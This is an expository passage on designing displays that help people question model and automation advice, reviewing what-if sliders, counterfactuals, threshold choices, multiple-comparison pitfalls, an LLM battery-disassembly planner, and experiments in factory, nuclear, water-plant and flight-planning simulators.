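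An average can also hide what the model does. Suppose that, as some input rises, the predicted risk goes from 10% to 30% for half of the patients and from 30% to 10% for the other half. The partial dependence is a flat line at 20%, and a user would conclude that the input has no effect on the prediction. If the display draws the individual curves behind the average, she can see them cross.

Sweeps can also produce impossible patients, like the one whose tumour had projections but no solid tissue. Suppose the heart model included diastolic pressure, the lower of the two readings from a cuff. To find the average predicted risk at a systolic pressure of 90, the program assigns 90 to everybody, including a man whose diastolic pressure is 100, and counts his predicted risk in the average. A simple formula like the invented one at least gives predictable results for such patients. A more flexible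 model can give almost any prediction where it had no past patients to fit, so a strange bend in the curve may come entirely from impossible patients.

Even when each slider is limited to values that occur in the data, a user can set impossible combinations, such as a systolic pressure of 90 with a diastolic pressure of 100. A designer can reduce this problem by linking inputs that depend on each other, so that changing a patient's weight also changes the body mass index, and by fading the parts of a curve where the data contain no similar patients. The display should still allow impossible inputs, clearly marked, because typing errors and faulty instruments produce them in practice, and someone responsible for a model should find out how it handles them.

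Varying several inputs together quickly becomes impractical. Ten values for each of the tumour model's six predictors would make a million combinations, if all six were numeric. Designers of simulation software have dealt with this problem for decades. *Visual Parameter Space Exploration in Time and Space* (Piccolotto, Bögl and Miksch, 2023) surveys 101 papers on interactive displays for models whose inputs or outputs involve space or time. In its example workflow, the system randomly samples settings, runs the model on each, and shows inputs and outputs together. The analyst then sorts or zooms in, forms a hypothesis about which settings work, checks it on a smaller region, and saves the good settings.

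Some systems replace a slow simulation with a surrogate, a faster and less accurate model. This keeps the display responsive, but some of what a user learns about the surrogate may not be true of the original simulation.

In one of the survey's examples, an analyst places sandbags and other barriers in a flood simulation and watches how high the water gets. Moving a simulated barrier predicts the effect of moving a real one, to the extent that the simulation models water accurately. When the physician switches off smoking, she cannot assume that the model's new prediction shows the effect of quitting.

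### Finding the nearest different answer

A physician may prefer to ask what would have to be different about a case for the recommendation to change. The program then looks for a counterfactual, the smallest change to the case that gives a different output. It searches the cases on the other side of the threshold for the *x*′ that minimises the distance *d*(*x*, *x*′) from the original case *x*.

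Suppose the clinic treats anyone whose risk is 20% or more. A risk of 20% corresponds to log-odds of −1.39, so our smoker's log-odds would have to fall by about 0.69. Not smoking would lower them enough, and so would a systolic pressure of 115 or an age of 46.

Which of these changes is smallest depends on how the program compares years with units of pressure. Programs commonly divide each change by the typical spread of that input and add up the results. With a spread of 10 years for age and 20 units for pressure, the change in age counts as 1.4 and the change in pressure as 1.7. If a fifth of patients smoke, the standard deviation of the smoking input is 0.4, and giving up counts as 2.5. Being fourteen years younger is therefore the nearest counterfactual.

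A sensible designer would lock age, and the program would then suggest lowering his pressure by 35 units. That suggestion still reflects only the formula, which doesn't account for how a doctor would achieve such a drop or what it might do to the patient. To get realistic suggestions, the designer has to specify which inputs people can change, how hard each change is and which inputs move together, because the model cannot supply this information.

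Counterfactuals are more useful as tests of the model. For example, a score might fall below 0.1 if the solid part of a tumour were two millimetres smaller. Two sonographers' measurements could easily differ by that much, so the gynaecologist would know that the recommendation depends on a measurement nobody can make precisely enough. If the change that flips the output has no medical meaning, such as a different clinic code, she has reason to distrust the model.

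The nearest counterfactual, though, by definition lies just across the threshold, where a small change in the model can most easily reverse the recommendation. Our smoker's risk without smoking is 19.8%. If the constant in the formula had been −4.98 instead of −5, that risk would have been 20.1%, and giving up smoking would no longer change the recommendation. The disagreements among Barreñada and colleagues' tumour models show that this is a practical concern.

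Showing several models at once can expose the problem. In *Clinical Consultant*, Flach describes how the team at Mile Two, a company he joined after McEwen's thesis, rebuilt the heart display to compare three published formulas: Framingham, Reynolds and a version of Framingham that uses body mass index. He hoped this would stop physicians from blindly applying a single formula. The idea goes back to 1990, when he and others proposed that computers should offer people a few different satisfactory solutions, since the optimal solution to a model is rarely the optimal solution to the real problem.

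If the three formulas give different results for a patient, the physician learns that the choice of formula matters for that patient, but not which formula to believe. She learns less when the results agree, particularly because two of the formulas come from the same study and could share its faults.

The designers also had to decide how much to show at once. The Mile Two display presented every formula's contributions side by side. A later version, Cardiac Consultant, showed all the risk estimates, but the physician had to select a formula to see its details. This simplified the screen, but she had to remember one set of contributions while looking at the next. The app took third place in a 2019 competition run by the health records software company Cerner. Flach acknowledges that, despite years of refinement, the group could not persuade the healthcare industry to adopt the displays, and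 that none of the apps was connected to a patient database.

### Comparing with past cases

All of these operations question the formula. To find out how patients like this one actually fared, the program can search past records for the closest matches and show what happened to them. It needs a distance for this as well. A usual choice for two patients *a* and *b* is

*d*² = Σ *w*ₖ (*a*ₖ − *b*ₖ)²,

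where *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ are their values for the *k*th input on a common scale, and *w*ₖ is the weight that the input receives.

A search for similar patients may be most useful when it finds no close matches. If the "similar" patients are all twenty years older or have a different kind of tumour, the case is unlike those the model was trained on. Checking for close matches also catches many of the impossible patients that users create with sliders.

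When there are close matches, their outcomes look more convincing than they should. If three of our smoker's ten closest matches had heart attacks, that would seem to confirm the model's 33%, but with only ten people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The program can narrow the interval by including more patients, but they will be less like him, because people who match on many inputs are rare.

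The choice of neighbours also depends on the weights. A high weight on age produces a different set from a high weight on blood pressure, possibly with a different proportion of heart attacks. A physician who can adjust the weights might, without meaning to, keep adjusting them until the neighbours support what she already thinks. And if most of the neighbours took drugs to lower their cholesterol, their outcomes are a poor guide to what will happen to the patient without the drugs.

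### Moving the threshold

A clinic has to choose a threshold as well as a model, and a display can show the effects of different thresholds. As a user drags the threshold, the program updates the number of past patients with the disease who score below it and the number without the disease who score above it. It can also show these errors separately for different groups of patients.

In an invented example, a model gives exactly correct risk scores to two groups of 1,000 women each, all with ovarian tumours. Among the older women, 500 have a risk of 30% and 500 have a risk of 5%. Among the younger women, 100 have a risk of 30% and 900 have a risk of 5%. The clinic refers anyone with a risk of 10% or above for cancer surgery.

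| | Older women | Younger women |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 175 | 75 |
| Cancers below the threshold | 25 (14%) | 45 (60%) |
| Benign tumours above the threshold | 350 of 825 (42%) | 70 of 925 (8%) |

The clinic misses 60% of the cancers in younger women and 14% of those in older women, even though the model is perfectly accurate in both groups. The gap arises because a larger share of the younger women's cancers occur in women at low risk. To find out whether the model is at fault, the clinic has to check whether, in each group, 30% of the women with a score of 30% have cancer.

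The clinic could reduce the gap by giving younger women a lower threshold. At 5%, it would refer all 1,000 of them and miss nobody. A younger woman with a risk of 5% would then have cancer surgery while an older woman with the same risk would not. The display helps the people who run the clinic see this choice, but they still have to decide which kind of inequality they find worse.

### False patterns from repeated looking

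A user who looks through patient records can mistake chance for a pattern, because the records are only a sample. She doesn't run this risk when she drags a slider to test the model's formula, even a hundred times, because the same input always gives the same output. Most displays put both activities on the same screen, so users can easily overlook the difference.

Suppose the model does equally well in every group, and a clinic makes 20 independent comparisons of its errors, such as between men and women, hospitals, or age bands. If each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a "significant" gap by luck, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The clinic could require each gap to be significant at the 0.25% level, which brings the overall chance back to about 5%, but it would then miss more of the real gaps.

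Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured how often people fall for such patterns. They gave 28 moderately experienced analysts an interactive tool and samples from an artificial population, and asked them to report any reliable observations. Since the researchers had created the population, they could check each claim against the truth. Over 60% of the claims were false. That share must depend on how many real patterns the population contained, and it would presumably have been lower if the patterns had been strong.

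The researchers also used questions and eye tracking to identify comparisons the analysts had made but not reported. Correcting statistically for every comparison, including those that produced no finding, worked about as well as checking the claims on a separate set of data. But ordinary software cannot track its users' eyes, and correcting only for the reported findings leaves out most of the comparisons.

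Hullman and Gelman (2021), in *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference*, doubt that counting comparisons is the right approach, because a single graph lets a viewer judge many things at once. They argue that a pattern is surprising only in relation to what someone expected, so anyone who looks at a graph is comparing the data with some model, usually one that she has never spelled out. To make that model explicit, they propose that the program generate replicated data from a model the user chooses and draw them in the same way as the real data. Replicated data are artificial data of the same size and form as the real ones. If the real graph looks like the artificial ones, the user has found nothing that the model doesn't already explain.

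A lineup is one way to do this. The clinic could chart the model's real errors by group and hide that chart among 19 charts of artificial data in which every group has the same error rate. If a colleague who has not seen the real chart can pick it out, the differences between groups are probably not due to chance, because a random guess would be right only 1 time in 20. Hullman and Gelman would rather use lineups to understand how data depart from a model than to test whether a difference is exactly zero, which it seldom is. The clinic would therefore ask which groups stand out and by how much.

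They also want software to show individual observations before averages, citing two online experiments by Nguyen and colleagues (2020) with novice analysts. Compared with people who saw only averages, people who saw individual data points were less than a fifth as likely to claim an effect without mentioning its size. They were also less confident, by 6 points on a scale of 100, and paid more attention to whether a graph showed 50 records or 1,000. A bar chart of error rates by hospital hides the number of patients, since a hospital with 12 patients gets a bar as wide as one with 1,200.

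Hullman and Gelman acknowledge that reference models could overload users or distract them from the data, and that people might rely on an unsuitable model because the software offered it. They also suggest setting some data aside so that analysts can check their discoveries on records they have not seen. This is probably the simplest protection for a clinic with enough patients, but rare groups, where a model is most likely to fail, seldom include enough patients.

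Their paper is a theoretical argument, but later work gives it some support. In *Odds and Insights*, Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) gave participants a task with many comparisons and paid them in a way that rewarded caution. The study found that displays of uncertainty could improve decisions and lead to fewer false discoveries than making no correction.

### Moving the cases instead of the sliders

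The physician's sliders change a patient's values but not the formula. Analysts often want to change the model itself, and interfaces traditionally give them a slider for each parameter, such as the weight on age. Endert, Chang and colleagues (2015), in *Semantic Interaction*, a report on a workshop about interactive data analysis, argue that this wastes analysts' expertise. An analyst may know that two documents belong to the same investigation but not know which of a thousand word weights to increase.

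In semantic interaction, an analyst drags two documents together, and the software calculates what change to the model would place them close together. One system, ForceSPIRE, also uses the analyst's highlighting, notes and searches to infer which terms matter to her. It then adjusts the weights of those terms and rearranges the whole collection.

When a doctor drags two patients closer together on a display because she thinks they are more alike than it shows, many different changes to the model's weights could fit the drag. Suppose the patients differ by 2 units in age and 1 in blood pressure, both on a common scale, and both inputs have a weight of 1. The squared distance between them is then *d*² = 4 + 1 = 5. If the doctor drags them closer until *d*² is 2, the software could reduce the weight on age to 0.25, which gives 1 + 1, or reduce both weights to 0.4, which gives 1.6 + 0.4. Each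 change would move all the other patients differently. The doctor might have meant neither, if she dragged the patients together because they share a condition that isn't in the data.

Endert and colleagues recognise that part of a user's idea can be lost when she translates it into parameters with sliders, or when software infers it from her gestures in semantic interaction. They hypothesise that less is lost with semantic interaction for some uses of complex models.

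When people correct a model by changing a chart, their gestures can be ambiguous. *Eliciting Model Steering Interactions from Users via Data and Visual Design Probes* (Crisan, Shang and Brochu, 2023) describes a study in which 20 data analysts could correct a model that sorted films by genre. The researchers showed them 50 films, with deliberate mistakes, in a table and three kinds of chart. The analysts could move, recolour or resize the marks while the researchers played the part of the model. One of the supposed mistakes was *Die Hard*, which the data listed as a holiday film and the model as an action film. Of the participants, 60% considered it only an action film and 35% thought it was both. Somebody who drags the film halfway between the two genres may mean that it belongs to both or that she isn't sure, and the software has to pick one meaning before it can learn from the gesture.

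Semantic interaction has a more basic drawback as a way to test recommendations. A doctor who drags patients into the groups she believes in is training the model on her own view, so when it places a new patient in the group she expects, it may only be reproducing that view. In studies of ForceSPIRE, the weights came to approximate the features that users had said they found interesting. That is useful for helping analysts search documents, but it doesn't make their interests a good guide to what is true. Endert and colleagues suggest that software could detect when a user is only seeking confirmation and show her conflicting evidence. The software would have to distinguish a biased user from an expert who is right, and the two might behave identically.

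It would be safer to keep the original model and compare it with the altered one on patients whose outcomes are known and whom the doctor has not moved on the display. If the altered model predicts those outcomes better, her changes have added useful information about patients to it.

### Selecting objects instead of describing them

Systems built on large language models usually take typed requests, so users must again translate what they want into commands, a step that direct manipulation was supposed to make easier. Pedretti, Contreras and colleagues (2026) restored visible objects to such a system in *Interactive and inspectable LLM planning for human-in-the-loop EV battery disassembly*. Their system plans how two robot arms should take apart a used electric car battery. Cameras and a detection program locate the parts, and an operator says which one she wants removed. A language model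 then lists the parts to remove in order, since screws must come out before the module they hold. A second call to the model checks the list, and a simple program deletes anything that doesn't match a detected object.

In the old interface, the operator typed her request and scrolled between the camera's detections and the plan. In the new one, each detected part has a button with the same name and number as its box in the picture, so she can select "screw 2" without describing where it is. She can delete a false detection before the model plans around it. She can also inspect the model's input, its first list, the corrected list and the items the program threw out. If a screw is missing from the plan, she can find out whether the detector overlooked it or the model left it out, and the two faults need different remedies.

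Deleting a detection is a what-if probe, because it changes the model's input and produces a new plan. One advantage over the physician's slider is that the operator can look at the battery. If the list of parts includes a screw that isn't there, she can see the error in the camera picture without relying on the language model. This matters because the automatic filter compares the plan only with the list of detections, so it doesn't catch false detections. The planner also cannot recover a part that the detector missed, and the filter doesn't check whether the plan is complete or in the right order.

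The final system produced a completely correct list for 95.9% of 600 test requests, compared with 82.4% for its predecessor. The researchers had used the same requests when choosing the model and its instructions, and they warn that accuracy on unfamiliar batteries may be lower. About one plan in 24 is still wrong, and the operator's role is to catch these errors.

In a pilot study, 12 people used both interfaces, half of them starting with the old one. The average time to decide on the plan fell from 46 to 27 seconds on the first task and from 36 to 23 on the second. Reported workload fell from 25 to 14 on a scale of 100, and everyone preferred the new interface. Pedretti and colleagues present these figures as descriptive and claim no statistical significance. The new interface also had a different layout and colours, so the buttons may account for only part of the improvement. The study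 did not measure how often participants accepted a wrong plan. They may have decided faster because the plans were easier to check, or because they checked them less.

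## Laboratory experiments on direct perception and direct manipulation

When people work better with a new interface, it is often hard to tell which of its features helped them. The new buttons for planning battery disassembly, for example, came with a new layout and new colours. *Effectiveness of direct manipulation interaction in the supervisory control of flexible manufacturing* (1992) compares direct manipulation with a conventional interface of letters and numbers for controlling a simulated factory. Such comparisons have a similar problem. People can only drag objects they can see, so switching to direct manipulation usually changes what they see as well as how they act.

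Kevin Bennett and colleagues at Wright State University in Ohio varied the two features separately, in an experiment they published in 2022.

### Four interfaces to one factory

Their participants supervised a simulated flexible manufacturing system, a group of computer-controlled machines that can each make several kinds of part. In such a factory, software usually sends parts from machine to machine, while a supervisor watches production and steps in when it falls behind. In *Representation Design*, Flach, Bennett and colleagues (2021) describe the early stages of designing an ecological interface for this work. They analysed the system using an abstraction hierarchy, like the one for the water tank, and an aggregation hierarchy, which divides a system into smaller and smaller components. They then turned their analysis into graphics.

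For the experiment, Bennett's group built an interface for every combination of the two features.

| | With direct manipulation | Without direct manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| With direct perception | Full interface | Perception only |
| Without direct perception | Manipulation only | Neither |

In a hypothetical example, a supervisor with the full interface might see that the line showing projected output of pump housings ends below the target, and drag the housings up the queue. With neither feature, she would have to work out the shortfall from figures and enter a command to move them.

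Six graduate students took part in eight sessions, which covered 32 simulated shifts at varying levels of difficulty. Each student used all four interfaces, so the researchers could compare the same person's work across interfaces. They measured both how the students carried out basic control actions and what the factory produced as a result.

| Level of measurement | Significant differences between interfaces | Feature of the better interface |
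|---|---|---|
| Basic control actions | 19 | Direct manipulation in 18 |
| Production outcomes | 41 | Direct perception in 38 |

Direct manipulation was mainly associated with better control actions, and direct perception with better production. This makes sense, because moving a part quickly is of little use to someone who can't see which part to move. The difference also counts against the explanation that participants simply tried harder with the interface they liked best, since the same feature would then probably have come out ahead at both levels.

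The interface with both features won 32 of the 60 comparisons and lost none at either level. It appeared in three of the six possible pairs of interfaces, and the other interfaces' 28 wins all came from the three pairs without it. Its lack of losses is therefore better evidence for combining the features than the totals of 32 and 28 wins.

The counts for each feature need similar care. When the full interface beats the one with only direct manipulation, the win counts toward manipulation, but both interfaces have it, so the comparison doesn't show whether manipulation helps. Even so, 18 of 19 and 38 of 41 are far above chance. If the winners were random and every pair were equally likely to differ, the better interface would have each feature about half the time.

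### Acting before a shortage

Participants prioritised parts ahead of need only when they used the full interface. The same six people also used the other three interfaces, so differences in foresight between people cannot explain this.

A worked example shows why the timing matters. Suppose the factory owes a customer 60 housings by the end of an eight-hour shift. At normal priority it makes 6 an hour, which would give only 48. At high priority it makes 10 an hour. If the supervisor raises the priority after *t* hours, the total is

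6*t* + 10(8 − *t*) = 80 − 4*t*,

so she has to act within five hours to reach 60. At that point the factory has made 30 housings and none is overdue. If she waits another hour, she will be four short whatever she does. A supervisor who responds only to late parts will therefore always respond too late to this shortage, even if she responds perfectly.

Many risks, like this one, require action before any loss occurs. The full interface could help because its user can see where production is heading without stopping to calculate, and can change the priority easily enough to make it worth doing for a shortage that is still hours away. With only one of these features, she would still have to do the calculation or put more effort into changing the priority. This explanation fits the result, though the experiment did not test it against others.

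Acting early can do harm, because moving the housings forward delays some other part and the expected shortage may never come. In this factory, the better production figures suggest that early action helped. It did so partly because the supervisor could work out a coming shortage from the rate of production and the time left. A patient's risk of deteriorating overnight is much harder to predict, so a display that encouraged doctors to treat it early might lead to a lot of needless treatment.

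### How far six students can take the argument

Six participants is a very small sample. If two interfaces were equally good and each participant had an even chance of doing better with either, all six would do better with the same one about 3% of the time, and at least five would about 22% of the time. If each person supplied only one comparison, only a unanimous result would be significant at the usual 5% level. Running many shifts measures each participant's performance more precisely, but the sample is still six people.

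These six participants had also taken part in a preliminary evaluation, which gave a weaker result. They may have needed practice before the interfaces made much difference, in which case the later result is a better guide to experienced users. But they may also have worked out which interface the researchers favoured. The main experiment had no new participants, so it is hard to separate these explanations, and the stronger result is not an independent replication of the weaker one.

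Bennett's group built all four interfaces. Building them together makes it easier to keep everything else the same, but designers who believe in direct perception may put less thought into the versions without it, so a team that preferred tables and commands might have built a better table.

The largest gap in the evidence is the size of the effects. Half a second saved on a mouse action and a missed production target each count as one difference. The count also depends on how many measures the researchers chose. If a participant makes more parts, her total output, share of targets met and final shortfall will probably all improve, so one improvement is counted three times. The counts show a consistent direction, but a factory manager could not use them to decide whether a new interface was worth buying. They also cannot establish that the two benefits simply add up, which would require comparing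 the size of each feature's effect with and without the other.

Finally, no learned model advised the participants. They judged the state of a factory, and nobody offered them a recommendation that might be wrong.

### Six months with the water plant

Experiments on DURESS, Vicente's simulated water-heating plant, followed people for much longer. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports a six-month study with a later version, DURESS II. One group used an ecological interface and the other a more traditional diagram of the pipes and instruments. Both groups started the plant up, adjusted it, shut it down and dealt with routine and non-routine faults. Overall, the group with the ecological interface detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for their effects faster.

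The three measures matter separately because an operator can notice a fault quickly and still blame the wrong component. She can also keep the water at the right temperature without knowing why it was drifting, for example by turning up the heater while a leak gets worse. An improvement in all three suggests that the ecological interface helped people understand the fault as well as react to it.

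At the end, the groups exchanged interfaces. This was useful because a display can help users by doing some of their work or by helping them learn how the plant behaves. If it only does the work, their performance should fall when they lose the display.

People also differed substantially, and they may not all have learned the same thing from the display. Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente studied learning on DURESS II over six months and concluded in 1998 that an ecological interface can give people a well-organised understanding of the plant, but only if they reflect on the feedback it gives them. Those who learned only the surface of the display could end up with shallow knowledge and perform poorly. This is a serious concern for any interface meant to help people question advice, because a doctor who learns only that a certain shape means "refer" has gained another rule to follow and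 is no better prepared for cases where the shape is misleading.

Unlike the factory experiment, the DURESS comparison changed several things at once. The pipe diagram shows only the physical plant, while the ecological interface also shows the balances of mass and energy. Its users therefore had more information as well as better graphics, and they might have kept some of their advantage even if the balances had been shown as a column of numbers.

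Practice can also erase a display's advantage, at least in ordinary work. Deerenberg, van Paassen and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of an Ecological Interface on Flight Training Effectiveness*, taught novice pilots to control the path and speed of a simulated aircraft. One group learned with an ecological display from 2005, the energy display that had made Flach's experienced pilots sceptical. At first, that group flew better and more consistently than the control group, without reporting more mental effort. Once both groups had stopped improving, their performance did not differ significantly. This doesn't prove that the groups were equal, but pilots who fly the same task often enough may learn to coordinate the throttle and stick without a display of the energy.

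Nobody can practise unfamiliar faults in advance, which may be why the ecological interface still helped with faults over six months on DURESS. There is also reason to distrust short trials in which everyone is new to the task, since an early advantage could mean only that people reach the same level of skill faster.

### Six crews in a nuclear simulator

Experiments in which students run a simulated water heater differ greatly from work in a control room. In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested ecological displays with six licensed crews from a working nuclear plant, on a simulator of its 1,200-megawatt reactor. Jamieson had already run a trial with professional operators at a simulated petrochemical plant, and its results agreed with much of the laboratory work.

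Each nuclear crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The researchers had designed ecological displays only for the turbine side of the plant, so they analysed only the turbine operators' performance. They compared three displays:

- The traditional display was a computer version of the plant's original wall panels.
- The advanced display kept the panels' diagrams but added small trend graphs and some configural graphics, which process experts had chosen.
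- The ecological display came from an analysis of the work domain, and operators went back to the traditional display for anything it did not cover.

Each crew faced three scenarios that plant procedures could resolve and three that they could not, using each display for one scenario of each type. The researchers divided each scenario at the first alarm. A watchful operator might notice a problem developing in the five to ten minutes before the alarm, and the crew spent about half an hour after it dealing with the disturbance. An expert observer gave points for actions that specialists had agreed on beforehand.

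The ecological display had a marked advantage only before the alarm in scenarios that no procedure covered. Elsewhere the three displays gave similar results, and they did not differ significantly overall. The effect of the display depended on both the scenario and the phase, and this interaction was significant (*p* = 0.02) and accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores.

This is close to what the theory predicts, since the conventional displays did just as well with the faults that designers had foreseen. The advanced display also had configural graphics, so adding some good graphics to a conventional design was apparently not enough. This supports Lau and colleagues' view that the analysis behind the graphics matters.

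The operators had also worked for years at a plant with the original panels and had only about seven hours' training on the new displays. If anything, this difference in experience should have favoured the traditional display.

The theory had also predicted that the ecological display would help after the alarm, when operators had to solve an unfamiliar problem, but it gave no advantage there. Lau and colleagues suggest that much of the work in this phase was carrying out decisions rather than making them, and point out that the ecological display gave operators no new way to control the plant. Bennett's results make this explanation more plausible, because the participants in his factory handled their controls better when they had direct manipulation. A simpler possible explanation is that all three displays had the same alarms, so all the operators learned of the trouble at the same time.

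The favourable result comes from only six short periods of monitoring with the ecological display, because each crew worked with each combination once. The researchers also adjusted the scores for the workload that operators reported, in order to isolate problem solving. But the newer displays had reduced workload, so adjusting for it could distort the comparison between displays. The observer could presumably also see which display the crew was using.

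The same experiment produced several papers, which a reader could mistake for separate confirmations. *Ecological Interface Design in the Nuclear Domain* (2008) is the group's fuller journal article. *Supporting Situation Awareness through Ecological Interface Design* (Burns, Jamieson and colleagues, 2007) reports how well the operators understood what was happening in the plant. The ecological display again helped in events beyond those the plant was designed for, but not where operators had procedures to follow. Because a different measure showed the same pattern, the observer's scoring is less likely to have produced the result, though the evidence still comes from the same crews.

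The trial also could not show how often operators would have raised false alarms, because every scenario contained a disturbance. This limitation matters a great deal for machine advice. Suppose operators notice 9 of 10 real faults with one display and 6 of 10 with another. The first display is clearly better if operators raise two false alarms a year with either, but perhaps not if they raise two hundred with the first.

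### The fields that researchers have studied

Bennett and Flach (2019), in *Ecological Interface Design: Thirty-Plus Years of Refinement, Progress, and Potential*, review the experiments in this tradition. They call ecological interface design "remarkably successful" at improving performance in fields governed by physical laws, such as process control. They add that researchers have largely ignored fields governed by people's intentions, such as information search, and that few have studied displays that use sound or touch instead of vision.

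Their conclusion about process control fits the experiments on DURESS and, more narrowly, those on the nuclear simulator. But they are two of the method's leading advocates, and they chose a targeted set of studies rather than trying to find every one. If researchers are less likely to publish studies in which an ecological display made no difference, a review like this will make the method look more reliable than it is.

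The neglected fields include many in which organisations use learned models. A program that ranks documents for a lawyer has to predict which ones she wants, and no conservation law determines that. She may also change her mind after reading the first document. A designer could still show her useful relations, such as which documents cite each other, but good results with water and steam give little reason to expect that seeing these relations would improve her judgement.

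A patient's care depends partly on physical laws, such as those governing blood circulation, and partly on the patient's wishes, hospital rules and the limited number of beds. The process-control experiments might therefore support using an ecological display for blood flow, but they offer almost no support for using one to show the risk that a patient will miss an appointment.

### From an unforeseen fault to a wrong recommendation

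The experiments support the claim that people who can see a system's physical constraints are better at noticing faults they were not prepared for. Evidence from DURESS suggests that they can also diagnose and compensate for faults better, although the nuclear trial found no such advantage once the alarm had sounded. These findings may not extend to noticing wrong recommendations, because the displays in these studies showed measurements of the plant that could contradict each other.

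Whether an operator can see a leak on the display depends on how the designer obtains the figures. In the leaking tank example, a meter measured the outflow, so the operator could see that half a kilogram a second was missing. Without that meter, the designer might calculate the outflow from the inflow and the falling level. With 2 kilograms a second coming in, the display would then show 2.5 leaving through the valve, and the figures would balance however large the leak became.

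Graphics drawn entirely from a learned model have the same weakness. For example, the bars still add up when the tumour model is wrong about a patient.

Advice may also change how people use a display. In the nuclear trial, operators had to watch the plant because nobody would tell them what to do. If a program recommended an action, they might look at the display only to find reasons to agree, or stop looking at it. None of these experiments measured over-reliance or under-reliance, since their participants had no machine-learning recommendation to accept or reject.

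A researcher could test this in Bennett's factory by adding a learned scheduler that recommends which parts to make first. The scheduler would give bad schedules in some shifts, perhaps because it learned from months when every machine ran at full speed and one machine has since slowed down. New participants would use the four interfaces, some with the recommendations and some without. The full interface would have helped if participants using it rejected more of the bad schedules, still accepted the good ones and produced more parts as a result.

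The researcher should also include a different kind of error, in which the schedule suits the machines but the model has misjudged tomorrow's orders. The graphics would show production on track to meet its target, even though the target was wrong. Participants might then trust the schedule more because they could see the factory carrying it out well.

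## Simulator trials with professionals who check automated advice

In the early 1990s, 30 airline pilots took a test much like the one proposed for Bennett's factory. A computer suggested routes around storms, and one suggestion was bad because the program treated the weather forecast as certain. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) compares three versions of the planning tool. The tool used an optimisation program rather than a model fitted to past cases, but the pilots, like the gynaecologist, had to judge a recommendation from a program that left out something important.

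### Four flights and three planning tools

Every version showed a map with the aircraft, the storms and the network of air routes. The pilot could compare up to four routes by flying time and remaining fuel, and switch between the current weather and a forecast for an hour ahead. The versions differed in how a new route got onto the map:

- With the sketching tool, the pilot clicked on one navigation point after another, and the computer filled in the fuel, times and best altitudes.
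- With the request tool, he could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- With the automatic tool, he could do all of this, but the computer also displayed a suggested route as soon as the case began.

Ten pilots used each version. They averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying and trained on the tool for about an hour and a half. They all then handled the same four flights in the same order.

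| Flight and computer's suggestion | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook: took the suggested route (sound) | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Oakland to Joliet: went north, as suggested (sound) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio: took the suggested eastern route (poor) | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans: went north, as suggested (debatable) | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

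Pilots with the sketching tool never saw the computer's suggestion, so their column shows how often they arrived at the same answer themselves.

On the Portland flight, everyone went north of the storm, but six of the pilots who sketched their own routes stayed further from it than the computer advised. Layton and colleagues traced the difference to one navigation point, where pilots building a route leg by leg had to choose between turning towards the destination and continuing north of the storm. To choose, they looked closely at that part of the map and saw that the shorter leg passed near the forecast storm. Several then wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved further north than predicted. Most pilots with a computer-drawn route looked at the whole route on a national map and decided it was fine.

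Both northern routes were reasonable, so this extra caution did not improve the sketching group's decisions. On the Oakland flight, sketching led to worse choices. Four pilots in that group chose southern routes into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in the group had not opened the wind map.

The flight to San Antonio tested how pilots would respond to bad advice. The suggested eastern route ran between two severe thunderstorms, which could grow and merge. The computer would have proposed a better western route to any pilot who relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and rain. Four pilots in the automatic group chose the eastern route, compared with one in the sketching group.

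Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, describe this result as one design causing four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. That is a strong claim to base on five people. If the same five pilots would have chosen the eastern route with either version, random assignment would still split them at least this unevenly about 30% of the time. The evidence from Portland is much stronger, because results as different as 2, 9 and 9 out of 10 would rarely arise by chance. The study therefore gives convincing evidence that a computer's proposal changes what professionals choose, but weaker evidence that a bad proposal makes them choose badly.

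### Testing the alternative instead of the advice

The automatic group made the most poor choices, even though its pilots explored the most. Nine of its ten pilots worked out routes on more than one side of the storms, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the request group. The pilots who accepted the bad route had therefore not simply stopped thinking.

Several pilots saw the suggested eastern route, drew a western one and opened the turbulence display. It showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes on the last third of the western route. They rejected that route because of this one defect and went back to the eastern one, without considering whether it had a worse defect. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred to go west.

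This is a problem for what-if tools in general, because a user may make dozens of changes and never examine the assumption that makes the advice bad. When the pilot drew a western route, he tested only that route, and his doubts about it made the computer's suggestion look better by default. To test the suggestion, he needed to ask whether it would still be safe if the forecast was wrong. The tool let him change the route and the limits on turbulence and rain, but it had no control for moving the storms.

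Sketching did not always protect pilots from the same mistake. One pilot chose each leg of his San Antonio route by steering away from the nearest storm, and ended up with the eastern route without any suggestion from the computer. He too said later that the western route was clearly better. Another flew around the eastern side of the weather and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Layton and colleagues conclude that making people do more of the work is too simple a design principle, because people who stay involved can still choose badly.

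They also object to explaining the results by over-reliance. The word fits the four pilots in the automatic group if it means only that they followed wrong advice, but it doesn't explain why they did. A designer who knows only that users trust the tool too much has little idea what to change. If she knew that the pilots never looked closely at the gap between the storms, she could make the program zoom in on it.

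Whether sketching is worthwhile depends on how often the computer is wrong. The following estimates assume that the Oakland flight is typical of good advice, that the San Antonio flight is typical of bad advice, and that the pilots' error rates hold generally. If one suggestion in ten is bad, switching from the automatic tool to the sketching tool adds 36 needless detours and prevents three dangerous choices in every 100 flights, or 12 detours for each dangerous choice avoided. If one in a hundred is bad, each dangerous choice avoided requires about 132 detours, which at eight minutes each add almost 18 hours of flying. An airline might still think that worthwhile. With ten pilots in each group, these numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a tool that protects people from bad advice can seem not worth using when most advice is good.

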